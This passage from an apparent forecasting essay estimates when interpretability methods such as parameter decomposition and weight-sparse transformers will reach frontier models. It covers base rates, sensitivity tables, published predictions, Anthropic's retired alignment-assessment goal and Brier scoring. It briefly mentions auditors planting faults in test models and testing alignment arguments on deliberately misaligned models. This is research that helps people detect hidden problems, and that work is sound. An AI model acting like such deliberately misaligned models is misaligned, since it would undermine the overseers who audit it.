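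The first row applies to each method separately. The ranges in the second row come from dividing and multiplying the guesses about cost by three, and the other ranges come from the effort multiplier. All the figures are meant to illustrate the procedure, and someone who knows one of these methods well should adjust them.

Gao and colleagues effectively agree with the second row, since they call training an interpretable frontier model by their method infeasible. If the three methods were independent, the chance that at least one of them or its descendants would arrive by the end of 2028 would be

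1 − (1 − 0.27)³ ≈ 61 per cent

A change of policy at one large laboratory could speed up or delay all three methods, so they are not independent and the true figure is somewhat lower.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the 27 per cent for the end of 2028.

| Change | New chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Arrival rate anywhere in its 95 per cent interval (0.7 to 3.9% a month) | 10 to 51% |
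| Effort multiplier from 0.35 to 1.8 | 13 to 51% |
| Five forgotten failures added to the record, each with 60 months of waiting | 15% |
| Influence functions left out of the record | 39% |
| Age-based estimate for weight-sparse transformers | 32% |
| Age-based estimate for parameter decomposition | 50% |
| Usable output scored yes | 31% |

The arrival rate and the effort multiplier affect the forecast most, and the arrival rate is uncertain because only six methods with a toy stage have arrived. Finding forgotten methods from the past decade would improve the forecast more than a more careful feature score, which would hardly help. Adding five forgotten methods would nearly halve the forecast.

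For an original method, the judgement about descendants matters as much as either of these. Parameter decomposition's chance by the end of 2028 would be 7 per cent if its share were a quarter instead of a half, and 20 per cent if it were three-quarters. For weight-sparse transformers, the guess about cost matters more than everything else. Even if a laboratory were certain to use them once they were affordable, the 2028 figure would rise only to 3 per cent.

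### Dated predictions by others

People in the field have published bolder predictions than these, usually without a probability. Most are about how well interpretability will work, while the forecast above requires only one partial result on a frontier model.

| Prediction | Deadline | Can it be scored in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: Anthropic's aim of reliably detecting most model problems | 2027 | no |
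| Eric Ho: researchers will fully decode neural networks | 2028 | no |
| Leo Gao: a prediction market on fully understanding a model | 2028 | no |
| Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026): interpretability in its alignment assessments | 1 October 2026 | partly |

The deadline for the aim Amodei described in 2025 is unclear, because "by 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The aim also needs a list of model problems and a detection rate that would count as reliable. Auditors could supply both by planting faults in test models. Nanda doubts that existing techniques are reliable, which suggests that the aim is unlikely to be met.

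Ho is the founder of Goodfire. The claim about 2028 comes from the host's introduction to a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, so the wording may not be Ho's own. The host gives no test for "fully decode". He or she also credits Goodfire with disentangling superposition, but Cammarata, who works there, has since argued that most neurons never needed disentangling. If people at one company can disagree about what has to be decoded, outsiders will struggle to judge whether anyone has done it.

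Gao's market is easier to score because its price is a probability that anyone can record on any day. Gao also had to decide how to resolve some awkward cases. The market resolves as a success even if AI assistants do much of the work. If AI kills everyone first, Gao would cancel the market or possibly count it as a failure. The main difficulty will be agreeing on whether a model is fully understood. No existing technique comes close to full understanding by Gao's strictest tests.

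A high price in this market would be consistent with the low figures for weight-sparse transformers, because researchers could fully understand a small sparse model by 2028 while the method remained far too expensive for a frontier model.

### A goal that has reached its deadline

Anthropic's goal is the only one of the four whose deadline has passed. On 19 February 2026, the company said it would use interpretability in its alignment assessments, aiming for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had "moderate confidence" in meeting this part of the assessment goal and high confidence in meeting the others. It said the risk was that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

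On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned. It said it wanted more time to consider which goals were most effective.

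Retiring a goal is different from meeting it. On the same page, Anthropic marks several other goals as completed. It had also expressed moderate confidence in one of these, on automated attacks against its own safeguards, and finished it almost three months early.

The interpretability part of the goal can reasonably count as a success, though the goal as a whole fell short because testing was limited. The evidence is in the system cards, including the attribution graph from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, which showed the auditors more than the model's behaviour did. But Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card in the same month that it set the goal, so it was mostly predicting that it would continue something it already did, which is much easier than predicting the arrival of a new method.

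### Recording and scoring the forecast

Someone who records a forecast should write it so that a stranger could settle it. For parameter decomposition, the record might read:

- **Question:** By 31 December 2028, will anyone publish a division of at least one weight matrix of a frontier model into pieces that add up to that matrix, with a test of which pieces matter for a given input?
- **Frontier model:** one of the five most capable on a named public ranking on the date of the result, or a borderline model under the coding rule.
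- **Descendants:** a separate question, without the requirement that the pieces add up.
- **Probabilities:** 14 per cent for the method itself and 27 per cent if descendants count.
- **Made on:** 5 December 2026, from a rate of 6 arrivals in 335 months, minus two points, with a multiplier of 0.8.
- **Judge:** a named person who did not make the forecast.

The record for weight-sparse transformers should also require a model that the developer sells for ordinary use. Otherwise, if OpenAI released a weight-sparse research model with the abilities of GPT-3, somebody could claim that it qualified as a borderline model.

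The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o:

(p − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

Suppose a descendant of parameter decomposition first reaches a frontier model in June 2028. The outcome is then 0 for the end of 2027 and 1 for the two later dates.

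| Deadline | Forecast | Outcome | Score | Score for the unadjusted base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 14% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| End of 2028 | 27% | 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| End of 2030 | 48% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In this case the adjustments for features and effort would have made the forecast worse. If nothing had arrived by the end of 2030, they would have improved it, lowering its average score from 0.17 to 0.11. Scoring the unadjusted base rate alongside the forecast is the only way to learn whether the adjustments improve forecasts. This will take many methods, because the scores for one method's three dates largely rise and fall together.

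Anthropic's goal can't be scored until somebody turns "moderate confidence" into a probability. If it means 60 per cent, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the interpretability part counts as met, and 0.36 if the shortfall in testing means the whole goal failed. If it means 75 per cent, the scores are 0.06 and 0.56. A reader could estimate the probability by checking how often goals given that label succeed, but two or three goals are too few.

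### What should change the forecast

The chance of meeting a fixed deadline should fall as time passes. Suppose none of the four waiting methods, influence functions included, arrives during 2027. That would add 48 months of waiting to the record and lower the rate from 6/335 to 6/383 a month. With only 12 months left until the end of 2028, the chance for each method and its descendants would drop from 27 to 12 per cent.

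Evidence about a laboratory's behaviour should change the effort multiplier. If Anthropic or OpenAI published results from applying an outside invention with no early use to its own models, a multiplier of 1.0 would be more reasonable than 0.8, and the forecast for 2028 would rise to 33 per cent. Goodfire, which employs several of the researchers behind parameter decomposition, now has access to OpenAI's models as an embedded assessor. This gives the method's inventors a possible route to a frontier model, but access alone justifies little change to the multiplier.

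Technical results should mostly affect the forecasts for the original methods. If researchers decomposed a whole model with several billion parameters into pieces that add up to its weights and pass the odd-one-out test, parameter decomposition should get more than half of the combined chance. A weight-sparse model that needed only ten times the usual compute would be a reason to revise the 10 per cent guess for 2030. For the local learning coefficient, the most useful result would be to show that the estimate reveals a fault auditors had missed, because the method would then have an early use. Methods with an early use get a multiplier of 1.3, which would raise the combined chance for 2028 to about 41 per cent, before any change to the feature score.

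A larger demonstration on a small open model should count for less. Yan and colleagues have already worked with a 27-billion-parameter model, and a similar result on one twice that size would not change the main uncertainty, which is whether anyone with access to a frontier model wants to try the method.
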